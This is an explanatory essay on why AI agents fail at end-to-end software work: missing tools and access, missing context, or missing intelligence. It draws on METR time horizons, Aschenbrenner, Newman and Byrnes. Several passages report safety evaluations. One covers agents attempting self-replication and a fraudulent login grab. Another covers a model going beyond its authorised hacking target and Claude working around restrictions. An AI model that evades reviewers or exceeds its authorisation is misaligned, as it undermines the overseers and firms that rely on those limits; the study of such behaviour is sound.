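# Why AI agents fail at end-to-end software work: missing tools or missing intelligence

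## What end-to-end software work asks of an agent

End-to-end software work means taking an unclear request all the way to a change that customers use and that keeps working. Language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write good code, and agents built on them can edit files, run tests and correct their own errors. Yet these agents often fail when given the whole job. One explanation is that they lack what a new engineer receives, such as an email account, a development machine and permission to release software. Companies already sell products that provide these. The rival explanation is that agents lack intelligence, since a capable engineer with a computer would build the missing tools and ask for the missing permissions.

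The argument depends on three terms that people often use loosely. A *model* is the trained language model without the software around it. An *agent* is a model running in a loop: it takes an action, sees the result and decides what to do next. The *scaffold* is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory; some writers call it a harness or framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, keeps a running record called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in which the scaffolds include ReAct, Claude Code and Codex.

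A *tool* is a function or program that the agent can call, such as a file editor, a command line or a browser. *Access* is an account, credential or permission that someone else must grant. *Context* is what the agent knows about the particular job, whether from its instructions, the files or earlier work. For example, a program that searches a company's records is a tool, and an agent can write one itself. The password to those records is access, and knowing which of forty databases to search is context.

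The *tooling gap* explanation is that agents fail because they lack tools or access that a human engineer has. The *intelligence gap* explanation is that they fail because the model reasons, plans or judges too poorly, whatever its tools. A third possible explanation is that agents lack context. An agent might have every tool and reason well, but still not know how a particular company does things.

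### One bug report in eight steps

Suppose a firm sells invoicing software, and a customer in Auckland writes that "some invoices are a day out". Nobody knows yet that last week's update made the program take the date from the server's clock, which is set to UTC, twelve or thirteen hours behind Auckland. Invoices created in the morning therefore carry the previous day's date, while those created in the late afternoon are correct.

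The agent first has to read the email, which requires a program that fetches mail and a login to the support inbox. It also has to know which product the customer uses and judge whether the software is at fault or the customer typed the wrong date.

Next the agent looks for the logs, the records that running software writes of its activity. A search program is enough of a tool for this. Access is harder to get, because logs can contain customers' data and a careful firm limits who can read them. The agent also needs to know which of the firm's services prints the date, and to pick out the few lines that matter from thousands that look alarming but are harmless.

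Reproducing the fault means making it happen on purpose, somewhere it harms nobody. The agent needs a development environment (a working copy of the product and everything it depends on), access to the code, and a test account with the customer's settings. Someone who knows about the time difference will try a morning invoice. An agent that tries a late afternoon one will see the correct date, and then has to decide whether the customer is mistaken or to keep looking.

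Writing the fix takes a file editor, a command line and permission to change the code. The agent should also know that the tax reports use the same date function as the invoice page. It could correct that function or patch only the invoice page, which would satisfy this customer but leave the tax reports wrong.

Then a colleague reviews the change. The agent needs a tool for opening a pull request (a proposed change that others can read and comment on) and an account with permission to open one. It also has to know who maintains the billing code and what that person requires. If the reviewer objects, the agent must judge whether the objection is sound or comes from misreading the change.

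Deployment releases the new version to customers. The tool may be a single command, but firms restrict who has permission to run it. The agent also has to know when releases are allowed. For example, a firm may not allow them in the last days of the month, when everybody sends invoices. The agent then has to judge whether to release to everyone at once or to a few customers first.

After the release, somebody has to watch the result. To do this, the agent needs a monitoring dashboard, permission to read it, and a scaffold that can restart the agent the next morning in Auckland, when the fault would show. It also needs to know how many errors the system produces on a normal day, so that it can decide whether a small rise justifies undoing the release.

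Finally, the agent answers the customer. It needs a tool that sends mail, permission to write in the firm's name, and knowledge of anything the support staff have already promised. It must also decide what to say about the misdated invoices already sent, which requires judgement and may depend on tax law.

Only reproducing the fault and writing the fix look much like a coding test.

### Why the two explanations look alike

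Suppose the eight steps are independent and the agent gets each one right with probability p. It then finishes the job with probability p⁸, which is 92% if p is 99% and 66% if p is 95%. So an agent that is right 95% of the time at each step still fails about a third of its jobs. Weak reasoning lowers the odds at every step, whereas a missing permission makes one step impossible. If the agent isn't allowed to deploy, the job fails however well it does the other seven steps.

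The difference is easy to see on one job but harder to see across many, because only some of them need the missing permission. The table below compares three imaginary agents on 100 jobs of eight steps each. "Better model" means one that makes a fifth as many errors per step.

| Agent | Jobs finished | Full access, same model | Better model, same access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 99% per step, lacks a permission that 28 jobs need | 66 | 92 | 71 |
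| B: 95% per step, has every permission | 66 | 66 | 92 |
| C: 95% per step, lacks a permission that 28 jobs need | 48 | 66 | 66 |

Agents A and B finish the same number of jobs for different reasons, so the score can't distinguish them. Changing one thing at a time reveals the difference. Full access greatly helps A but does nothing for B, while a better model greatly helps B but barely helps A. Agent C has both problems, and fixing only one leaves it at 66, while fixing both would bring it to 92.

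We can therefore test real agents by changing the tools while keeping the same model, then changing the model while keeping the same tools. The context has to stay the same in both tests, which is difficult because a tool can also carry context. For example, a deployment script written by a firm's engineers contains much of their knowledge about how the firm deploys, so an agent that does better with the script may be benefiting from the tool or from the knowledge. Changing the model can also change the tools, because a better model may write the tool that the weaker one lacked. We would expect that kind of gain if the weaker model failed because of an intelligence gap.

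Real steps are also not independent. If the agent reproduces the wrong fault, it will write the wrong fix, and if a test fails, it can go back and try again. METR runs each agent six times on every task. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had made independent errors at a similar rate on every task, nearly all the results would have been mixed, so its failures depended largely on the task. METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the agents, and it takes most of its task times from people who finished. Repeated failure on a task therefore doesn't prove that the agent lacks access, because the task may require something the model cannot do.

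### How far agents have come

The best-known measure of progress is METR's *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR first has people do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, a kind of average that one very slow person cannot drag far upward. The agent then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as human time t rises:

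P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The constants a and b come from the agent's results. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which P equals one half, so log t = a/b.

David Rein, a METR researcher who worked on the paper, described some of the tasks on episode 47 of the podcast AXRP. In one that takes seconds, the agent must pick the file likely to hold a password from a few file names. In another that takes minutes, it must write a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a small table of data. In a task near the top of the original range, at roughly eight hours, it must repair a neural network that someone has partly scrambled.

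In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. By the end of that year it was nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, according to AXRP, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, finds that progress is still fast and getting harder to measure. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and the gains continue where a program can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

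The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tenfold increases in the horizon also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The recent gains are more impressive because they are in the range where longer tasks really are harder.

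An agent can't reliably do every job shorter than its horizon. METR (2026) warned against several such misreadings in a January 2026 note by one of the paper's main authors. The horizon measures human labour, not the agent's working time, and agents usually finish much faster than people. Some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, far above the 50% used to define the horizon. If a job consisted of eight independent tasks, each at the agent's 50% horizon, the agent would finish it about once in 256 attempts. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. On tasks that require using a graphical interface, METR had found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because the models saw poorly. An agent that can monitor a release only through a graphical dashboard would have the same difficulty.

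The tasks in METR's established suite are also cleaner than the Auckland job because they are self-contained, well specified and can be scored by a program. *Against the METR graph*, a hostile review by Witkin, quotes the original paper's list of differences from real work, which includes that no task involves other agents, few require economy with a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. The suite leaves out vague emails, reviewers with opinions and releases that reach paying customers. It also leaves out most of the tooling gap, because METR gives the agent what it needs before timing begins.

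Results from real work are lower. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed on their own 46% of its internal research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. The 25% figure is some evidence against the view that agents have mastered coding and fail only at the tasks around it, although writing such code also requires knowing the large system it belongs to. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on the group's own tasks.

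Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He calculates that projections from benchmarks overstate the real horizons 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. He concedes that part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. An expert who knows the field may need a tenth of the time that METR's testers took, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company.

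Judgement probably accounts for some of the remainder. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

None of these comparisons separates the tooling gap from the intelligence gap, because real work differs from a benchmark in its tools, its context and its demands on judgement all at once. The rise in METR's time horizon does not separate them either. Writing about the spring 2026 results in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus argues that much of the recent advance likely came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses, more than from larger models. He may be right, but METR's curve cannot confirm it, because METR chooses a suitable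 scaffold for each model and adjusts it to remove spurious failures, so both the model and the scaffold may have changed from one point to the next.

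## The case that agents lack tools and access

A language model answering in a chat window is much like an engineer in a locked room who can communicate only by passing notes under the door. Given the Auckland complaint about misdated invoices, she could suggest a plausible fix to the code, but she couldn't read the logs, run the program on a morning invoice or ask the customer a quick question. If her fix failed, we would learn little about her ability.

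Missing tools block some steps and make the others less reliable. An engineer who can run the program finds most of her own mistakes before anyone else does, but an agent that can't run it lacks this check. On this view, giving agents the tools an engineer normally has at work should produce large gains even if the model doesn't improve. Intelligence also can't replace everything that is missing, since even a clever engineer is stuck if the firm won't give her a password.

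The analogy shows only that failure in the locked room is weak evidence that the person inside can't do the work. She might still be a poor engineer, but we would have to give her a computer to find out.

### Aschenbrenner's three remedies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had the raw intelligence to do a good part of many people's jobs but was "hobbled". He compared ChatGPT to "a human that sits in an isolated box that you can text". He said the model had no long-term memory and no information about the user's company, could barely use a computer, could manage only short exchanges and mostly answered without reasoning first.

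Aschenbrenner called the removal of these limits "unhobbling". As evidence, he cited METR's tests, in which GPT-4 completed 5% of a set of agent tasks as a base model, with only its initial training on text. It completed 20% with the further training it had at release, and nearly 40% with better training, tools and scaffolding. The rise from 5% to 20% came from training, which changes the model itself, and the rise to nearly 40% came from both training and tools, so the share of the gains due to tools is unknown.

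His first remedy was onboarding. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee five minutes into the job, who hasn't read the company's documents or code or talked to the team. Models could take in increasingly long texts, from about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-3 to more than a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini had learned a rare language from a dictionary and grammar in its prompt. Aschenbrenner thought a model could learn about a company the same way, by reading its documents and code.

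The second remedy was to let models use more computation while answering. He treated each token as a word of inner monologue, at 100 words a minute, so a 40-hour week is 240,000 tokens and a few million tokens would be months of work. He estimated that the models of 2024 could think coherently for the equivalent of a few minutes. Given millions of tokens, they went off course or got stuck. He guessed that a little reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful results, might teach them to plan and correct their errors.

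To estimate the gain, Aschenbrenner used a result from the board game Hex, where about 16 times more computation during play could replace 10 times more during training. If the same held for language models, 10,000 times more thinking would be worth roughly 1,000 times more training, which is comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the result is a loose guide to office work.

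The third remedy was to give the model full use of a computer, so that it could join video calls, email colleagues, read shared documents and use the company's applications and development tools. Aschenbrenner expected the three remedies together to produce a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027. This agent would join a company, learn the job as a new employee would, open pull requests and work alone on a large project for weeks. It might need a base model only somewhat better than GPT-4. He also thought firms would adopt it more easily than earlier, weaker systems because they wouldn't have to rebuild their procedures around it. He admitted that the margins of error were large and that unhobbling might lead only to expert chatbots.

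Of the three remedies, only computer use is strictly a form of access. Onboarding supplies context, and longer thinking improves the model's reasoning, which is what agents need if the intelligence gap explanation is right. Aschenbrenner could therefore be right that models are hobbled even if missing access explains only a minority of their failures. He wrote that computer use would have to go hand in hand with longer thinking. Using a computer takes skill as well as permission, as METR's results on graphical interfaces showed.

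In 2024, a reader replied to Aschenbrenner on an internet forum that the gap between chatbot and agent looked "stubbornly large". The reader used an AI coding assistant and had found that longer context helped less than expected, because the models had poor working memory and lost track of what they were doing. More thinking would help only if the model stayed on track, and to the reader, Aschenbrenner seemed to have restated that problem. The reader thought models would probably get full use of a computer within a few years, but with limited benefit until somebody solved the memory problem.

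In December 2024, just after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, the reader added a partial retraction, conceding that Aschenbrenner had evidently known more than he could say and that extra computation while answering did seem to produce better reasoning. The reader did not withdraw the objections about long context and computer access. But the retraction counts somewhat against the tooling-gap explanation, because the model that changed the reader's mind reasoned better without any new access.

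### Agents that had tools in 2023

Researchers at ARC Evals, the group that became METR, had already run a version of this experiment a year before Aschenbrenner wrote. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested whether agents could acquire money and computers and copy themselves. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, all of which could run commands on a server. Three could also use a text-only browser and delegate work to fresh copies of themselves. For many tasks, the researchers also supplied resources such as a cloud computing account, a telephone service, an email address and a debit card.

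The twelve tasks ranged from finding a password in a file to obtaining a consenting student's university login with a fraudulent email. The agents succeeded in 9 of 48 attempts, and all 9 successes were on four of the easier tasks.

In many of the failures, the agent already had the access it needed. One agent stopped looking for the telephone service's credentials after a single guess, and another wrongly decided that its credentials were invalid. In the fraudulent email task, an agent researched a different person with the same name as the target, then tried to register for web hosting under an invented address even though it had a working email account. An agent that had to set up its own program to restart automatically ran a command that would have shut the program down if the real one had been on that machine.

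Poor tools also caused problems. One browsing session ended at a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and a person had to correct a fault in the browser by hand. Kinniment and colleagues wrote that the quality of scaffolding and prompting seemed to matter a great deal, and that their results did not establish an upper limit on what the models could do. In their comparisons, GPT-4 completed two tasks with only a command line and four when it could also browse and delegate. A pre-release version of GPT-4 completed one task with nearly the same scaffold as the latter. The tools and the model's training both seem to have mattered, although each agent tried each task only once.

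A critic on a forum blamed the scaffold after all four agents failed to count the dogs in a photograph stored on the server. The critic gave ChatGPT the task in an ordinary chat, ran its script by hand and reported back only the errors, and the script produced reasonable counts. The critic thought a moderately technical person could get public models through nearly all the tasks. A member of the research team answered that some agents had solved the dog task in other runs, and that solving the pieces of a task is different from finishing it alone. Agents often came close and then failed on something very small.

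The critic's result is odd evidence that agents fail for lack of tools, because ChatGPT had less access than the agents that failed. But a person ran its script, passed on the errors and could tell when the answer looked reasonable. We can't tell from this whether the original scaffold was bad or the person supplied judgement that the model lacked.

Another programmer rebuilt the experiment with GPT-4, a command line and an ordinary Chrome browser, and spent two or three hours improving the instructions. The new agent completed every task that any of the original agents had, and also created a Bitcoin wallet, which none of them had done. It partly succeeded at counting the dogs. The programmer skipped the last three tasks, expecting failure. Changing the scaffold therefore added about one task in nine, though later experiments have swapped scaffolds on a far larger scale.

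A third forum reader suggested a better control, in which a human programmer would work from the same prompts and with the same clumsy browser as the model. The reader suspected that an average programmer would eventually finish most of the tasks. If so, the tools of 2023 were slow and awkward but sufficient, and the agents failed mainly for other reasons.

### The tax forecast

In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a May 2025 discussion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken when an agent would be able to do his taxes, including searching his email for receipts and working out which Amazon purchases were business expenses. Bricken answered that it was "actually not that hard, but you need to connect all the pipes". He said the Amazon part was difficult because the agent would need a memory system and access to all of Patel's accounts.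 Douglas said one person-month of effort would solve problems like searching Patel's email.

Both men hedged these remarks, which on their own seem to blame only missing tools. Douglas did not expect an agent to do taxes with a high degree of trust by May 2026, though he was confident that agents would reliably handle receipts for company expense reports by the end of that year. He said that completing a whole tax return depended on whether someone cared enough to train a model to interpret the tax code. Such training would change the model itself, so connecting it to more tools and data would not be enough.

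In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel summarised his guests' forecast more boldly than they had put it to him. In his version, by the end of 2026 an agent would go through a person's email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, write to people for missing invoices, decide which costs were business expenses, ask about the doubtful ones and file the tax return. Patel was sceptical, and put even odds on an agent being able to do a small business's taxes by 2028.

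Later in 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a position close to Bricken's in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. In his view, agents outside coding suffered more from missing context and trouble with particular tasks, especially the details of using a computer, than from a lack of intelligence. He thought people could solve much of this quickly if they put in the work.

In March 2026, tax experts told CBS News, in *Should you use AI to file your taxes?*, that general-purpose AI could not yet prepare an accurate return. A New York Times test, described in PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing*, is more informative because it gave four chatbots all the necessary forms for eight fictional tax situations. The chatbots still got the refund or the amount owed wrong by more than $2,000 on average, and better access to documents would not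 have prevented those errors. Someone who blames missing tools could still reply that human preparers use tax software, which does the arithmetic and applies the current rules.

Agents can now use that software too. In March, TaxGPT (2026), which sells AI to accountants, announced an agent that reads a client's documents, opens the firm's tax program in a browser, enters the figures and flags anything that needs human judgement. An accountant then signs off the return. The agent starts from documents already in the firm's folders or intake software, so it doesn't have to chase missing invoices, as Patel described. In October, the accounting suite CCH Axcess also added an agent. *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation* (O'Bannon, 2026) presents the agent's work as a starting point for professional review.

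These products show that connecting agents to tools and data was feasible, as Bricken said. They don't show that an agent can be trusted with the whole job, and only weeks remain for the full version of the forecast to come true. But current models may be less error-prone than the chatbots were, since the strongest models for using a computer came out after the filing season.

### The access agents have now

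OpenAI released one of those models, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. Developers had usually connected an agent to each application through an API, an interface built to let one program control another. According to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), Astra instead works through browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does. Developers therefore no longer have to build a separate connection to each application. OpenAI's business page *GPT-6 Astra* contrasts the model with systems that require firms to build custom integrations and redesign their workflows. Avoiding that work is close to the advantage Aschenbrenner predicted for his remote worker.

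OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a model with broad access. According to the announcement, the model can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar and draft summaries in a user's email. It can also install and test software, troubleshoot problems that appear on the screen, and build a website and put it online. OpenAI released two newer models in November, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use at lower cost. The table compares these capabilities with what Aschenbrenner found missing.

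| Missing in June 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use of a computer | Available, though agents still make mistakes |
| Thinking before answering | Standard in leading models |
| Long-term memory | Partly available: in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra keeps notes and can search earlier parts of a long session |
| Working alone for long periods | Hours on well-specified tasks, but not yet reliably weeks on a company project |
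| Knowledge of the company | Depends on what the firm lets the agent read, and on what it has written down |
| Contact with colleagues | Astra drafts email and asks its user questions while it works, but OpenAI's announcement does not list video calls |

Most of the tools therefore exist, and agents that have them still fail at many computer tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests agents on operating ordinary software, and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The scoring gives partial credit, so Astra probably completed fewer than 72.6% of the tasks. Both models could use the computer, so a lack of access to it can't explain the points they lost.

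Agents often still lack permission. At launch, OpenAI left Astra off for business customers until an administrator enabled it. The invoicing firm would also have to give the agent a login to its release system before the agent could deploy the corrected date function.

A well-behaved agent stops when it lacks such a permission. Codex has an automatic reviewer that can refuse an agent's actions. In one test, OpenAI made the reviewer easy to evade and set a task that could be completed only by evading it, but Astra never tried to get around a refusal. In a separate test with difficult or impossible hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Sol, the older model, sometimes got past a barrier that would stop Astra, so missing permissions may now block more jobs than they used to.

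An administrator can grant a permission in minutes, but whether the firm wants to depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how serious they are. A firm that has watched an agent patch the invoice page and miss the tax reports has good reason to keep it away from the release system. In that case the agent lacks access because it lacks judgement, and the firm would not change its mind if the agent had better tools.

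## The case that an intelligent agent would build the tools it lacks

A firm can keep an agent out of its release system, but nobody has to give an agent a tool that it could write for itself. An engineer who has no program for searching the logs will write one before lunch. If an agent abandons the Auckland job for want of the same program, critics of the tooling-gap explanation blame the agent's intelligence. Their argument has four steps:

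1. A mind as capable as an engineer's, if it needs a tool and can write and run code, will build the tool.
2. Agents can write and run code.
3. Agents fail for want of tools and do not build them.
4. So agents do not have minds as capable as an engineer's.

The conclusion follows if the other three statements are true. People who hold this view can agree with Aschenbrenner that a missing tool stopped the job, but they disagree with him about why it was still missing. They would also expect less benefit from giving the agent that tool. The agent could then finish this job, but the next one would need a different tool, and the agent wouldn't build that either.

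### Newman's list of missing abilities

Steve Newman, who helped create Writely, the start-up that became Google Docs, had been a software engineer for nearly 40 years when he asked in 2023 what an AI would need to do his job. In *I'm a Senior Software Engineer*, on his blog Second Thoughts, he listed six abilities that the language models of the time lacked. They had no lasting memory, so they came to every task like a new employee on the first day. They couldn't explore a hard problem by trying ideas, dropping the bad ones and testing the riskiest part first. They were poor at puzzles such as an unexplained crash, where an engineer rules out causes until one is left. GPT-4 also lacked clarity of thought, and would repeat a mistake right after he pointed it out. The last two abilities were judgement and a sense of what other people know, though he thought it too early to assess either.

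None of the six is a tool. Newman considered some tool-like remedies, such as connecting a database as memory, but doubted they would be enough. A good engineer recalls the right fact unprompted, for example that a proposed change will break something elsewhere in the code.

One of his stories shows an engineer building a tool he lacked. Writely let several people edit a document at once, so it had to keep sending each person's changes to a server. In 2005 many connections were too slow to send the whole document every few seconds, and the standard algorithms for finding what had changed were too complicated for the browsers of the day. Newman wrote a simpler program that worked inwards from both ends of the document to the first and last differences, and sent only the text in between. That was also too slow, because it took one step per character. After a few discouraged days, he had the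 program compare about 500 characters at a time, which cut 10,000 steps to 20. It then used binary search to find exactly where the versions diverged.

Newman gave GPT-4 the same problem in two chats. With hints, it came up with all three ideas at different points but never combined them. With few hints, it sometimes thought of one, comparing several characters at once, but never the other two. Every program it wrote was wrong, too slow or both. But it gave good advice when he asked how to merge edits from several people, suggesting a known technique and then a free Google library that came from Google Docs.

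So GPT-4 was good at choosing an existing tool and bad at making a new one under an awkward constraint, as the tool-building argument predicts. This evidence comes from only one problem and one old model. A reader of the post blamed the way models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes it hard to work on single characters. That might explain some of the errors, but not why GPT-4 proposed working from both ends and then dropped the idea.

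GPT-4 in a chat window also couldn't run code, so it didn't meet the argument's second condition. Newman ran its programs and told it what happened, so the failure is harder to blame on the chat window. He didn't try this on larger tasks because he saw no way to fit months of debugging into a chat session. His list therefore describes a model in Aschenbrenner's isolated box, and the model may have lacked some of the listed abilities only because it was isolated.

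In August 2025, Newman wrote in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* that current systems still lacked something but that he no longer knew what. ChatGPT, for instance, had a form of memory by then. He wrote that models do everything "in their first hour on the job", and that GPT-5 could solve PhD-level problems but, by many accounts, often misjudged which questions needed thought.

Three months later, *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) described small teams whose agents built tools, including tools for improving their other tools. One programmer, Jesse Vincent, would describe a new skill he wanted, and Claude would write the instructions and test them on other agents. Newman had been confident that full automation of software engineering was years away, but that confidence was now "shaken, but not yet broken". The projects he knew of were small and new, and people still decided which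 tools were worth having.

By April 2026 he was working this way himself. In a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall*, he described about 15 personal projects whose code Claude had written and he had never read. He called the models amazing but said they were still far from matching people at everything, although "far" might now mean five years. He found it frustratingly hard to give examples of what they couldn't do, and worried that this meant he was wrong.

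### Byrnes on learning without help

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, supports the argument by comparing AI systems with people. In 2025 he pointed out that people have started companies and gone to the moon without angels assigning tasks and keeping the project on track. The AI systems of the time needed people to do this for them. A reader replied that most employees also have a manager who assigns their tasks and oversees the larger project.

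In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), Byrnes made a narrower point. Over thousands of years, he wrote, billions of humans invented language, mathematics, science and the world economy "without angels dropping new training data from the heavens". His argument is about learning, though humanity also had to make its own tools. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge, and doubts that language models can keep building new knowledge for years on end.

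Byrnes's reason is that a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while it works. Suppose we train a model to imitate a game-playing program that is improving over a million rounds of practice, and then freeze the model. The program improved by changing its own weights, but the frozen model would have to reproduce all that learning using only the temporary values it computes as it reads. He thinks models can imitate a few steps of learning this way but not millions, because the only practical way to find out what millions of steps lead to is to run them.

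If Byrnes is right, no tool an agent builds for itself will fully make up for this. An agent can write a good filing system for its notes, but Byrnes argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old replace an expert who has spent 20 years in the field. When a reader asked about an agent that records new facts in a database and looks them up later, Byrnes replied that people could call this continual learning, but he meant something else.

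His comparison with humanity is weak evidence of what one engineer does in an afternoon. An engineer uses computing tools that already exist, and she learned most of what she knows from other people. Another forum reader suggested that models could similarly pass on what they had learned, with each contributing to the training data of the next. Byrnes thought this might work a little, but that the models would also pass on their mistakes and get worse over time.

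Byrnes warned readers not to conclude from the March post that language models are dumb, or that they can't reach superintelligence. He does doubt that they can reach it, but partly for other reasons. The Auckland job takes days, not decades, and the programs it needs resemble thousands that models have already seen, so his argument matters more for unfamiliar work. In a February 2026 interview, he guessed that if he spent a year inventing a complicated programming language and kept it off the internet, a coding agent would be worse at using it than he would.

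### When an engineer wouldn't build the tool

Coding agents can now run code, which GPT-4 could not do in Newman's chats. But that is not enough if the code can't reach the systems it needs. Newman lets Claude work without asking his permission for each action, but keeps it inside a container, an environment partly closed off from the rest of his computer. If a container had no network connection, an agent inside it could write a correct mail program but couldn't use it to send email.

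Engineers also build fewer of their own tools than the argument suggests. Three people took Writely from concept to launch in 100 days, which was possible only because browsers already contained a basic word processor that a little-known setting switched on. After Google bought the company, Newman moved its documents onto Bigtable, a database built by some of Google's most respected engineers. Writing his own database would have been a poor decision. A fairer claim is that an engineer will build the tool, install it or ask for it. Agents can do some of this too. Claude had Newman install a Mac utility, which he knew almost nothing about, so that he could open the right window with one click.

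Building a tool may also cost more time than it saves. It pays only if

time saved per use × number of uses > time to build

Newman has a browser extension that clicks five buttons for him whenever he joins a video call. It took a couple of minutes to make and saves 15 seconds about three times a day, so it made up that time within three days. But he never built the filter he had always planned for his daily newspaper email, and he isn't sure whether that was wise or lazy.

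An agent may use a tool far fewer times than an engineer would. Suppose a script takes 20 minutes to write and saves five minutes per use. An engineer who uses it weekly recovers the time in a month. An agent that needs the script once, and keeps neither the script nor any memory of it, loses 15 minutes by writing it. The agent is right not to build it, even if it looks foolish to someone who watches it do the same job 50 times. A scaffold that saved scripts between jobs would make building worthwhile without any change to the model. This reasoning doesn't apply when the agent can't do the job without the tool, because the tool is then worth as much as the job.

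An agent must also notice that a tool is missing. To reproduce the Auckland fault, it might need a short script that runs the invoicing program as if the server's clock read nine in the evening UTC, when it is morning in Auckland. An agent that hasn't thought about time zones won't realize it needs the script. It also isn't always obvious what a piece of software needs. Edward Yang points out in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* (2026) that crash reports would be absurd in a private calculator script but may be essential in a program for customers.

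People also find it hard to notice which tools they lack. Newman was about three-quarters of the way through building his message filter before he understood what he was making. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had written many skills for his own agents, but realised only during their conversation that he had built himself almost no screens for viewing the results. Still, noticing what is missing is part of being a good engineer. An agent that writes any script on request, but never thinks of one itself, falls short of an engineer in the way the argument describes.

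### Why an agent can't write itself an email account

An agent that lacks an email tool can write a simple mail program in minutes, because the rules for exchanging mail are public and many programming languages come with code that follows them. But to answer the customer in Auckland, it also needs someone at the invoicing firm to give it an account, a password and permission to write in the firm's name.

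An agent without a company email account could run its own mail server, but the owner of an internet domain can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. Receiving servers check that list and may reject the agent's message or treat it as spam. The agent could open an account with a free provider, but the customer would have good reason to distrust a message about invoices from an unfamiliar address. It could also guess a colleague's password, but that would be unauthorized access. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping, so not obtaining access is sometimes the right behaviour.

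Newman receives a few hundred messages a day through email, Slack, WhatsApp and other services. Claude wrote him a filter that collects them, uses a language model to pick out the few urgent ones, and shows him those. The urgency check takes about one line of code and a page of instructions, but the connections to the services were "far and away the worst part", he told Cognitive Revolution. For WhatsApp, Claude had to study the database to learn how to tell a reply from an original message.

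Claude therefore built the tool, but only because Newman already had the accounts and let his software read them. That access may not last. Newman said many companies were thinking about closing the interfaces that outside programs use to reach their services, and that Slack had talked about it. If Slack did so, his filter could no longer read his Slack messages, no matter how intelligent the agent that wrote it was. Newman also hasn't let an agent answer his mail, partly because of the security risks.

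Besides tools and access, an agent needs some facts that other people know. Before choosing Bigtable, Newman spent weeks reading design documents and talking to the people who ran and used Google's storage systems. Much of what they told him was out of date, and some of them favoured the system they had built. Years later, after a larger company had bought another of his start-ups, his team had to estimate the cost of running its software there. Perhaps one or two senior engineers knew enough about the data to help, but they were too busy.

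Newman thinks an agent could now answer many such questions by writing a hundred small programs to examine the data. An agent can therefore sometimes build tools instead of asking someone, if the data contains the answer and the agent has permission to read it. It couldn't learn from the logs, for example, what the support staff promised the Auckland customer by telephone.

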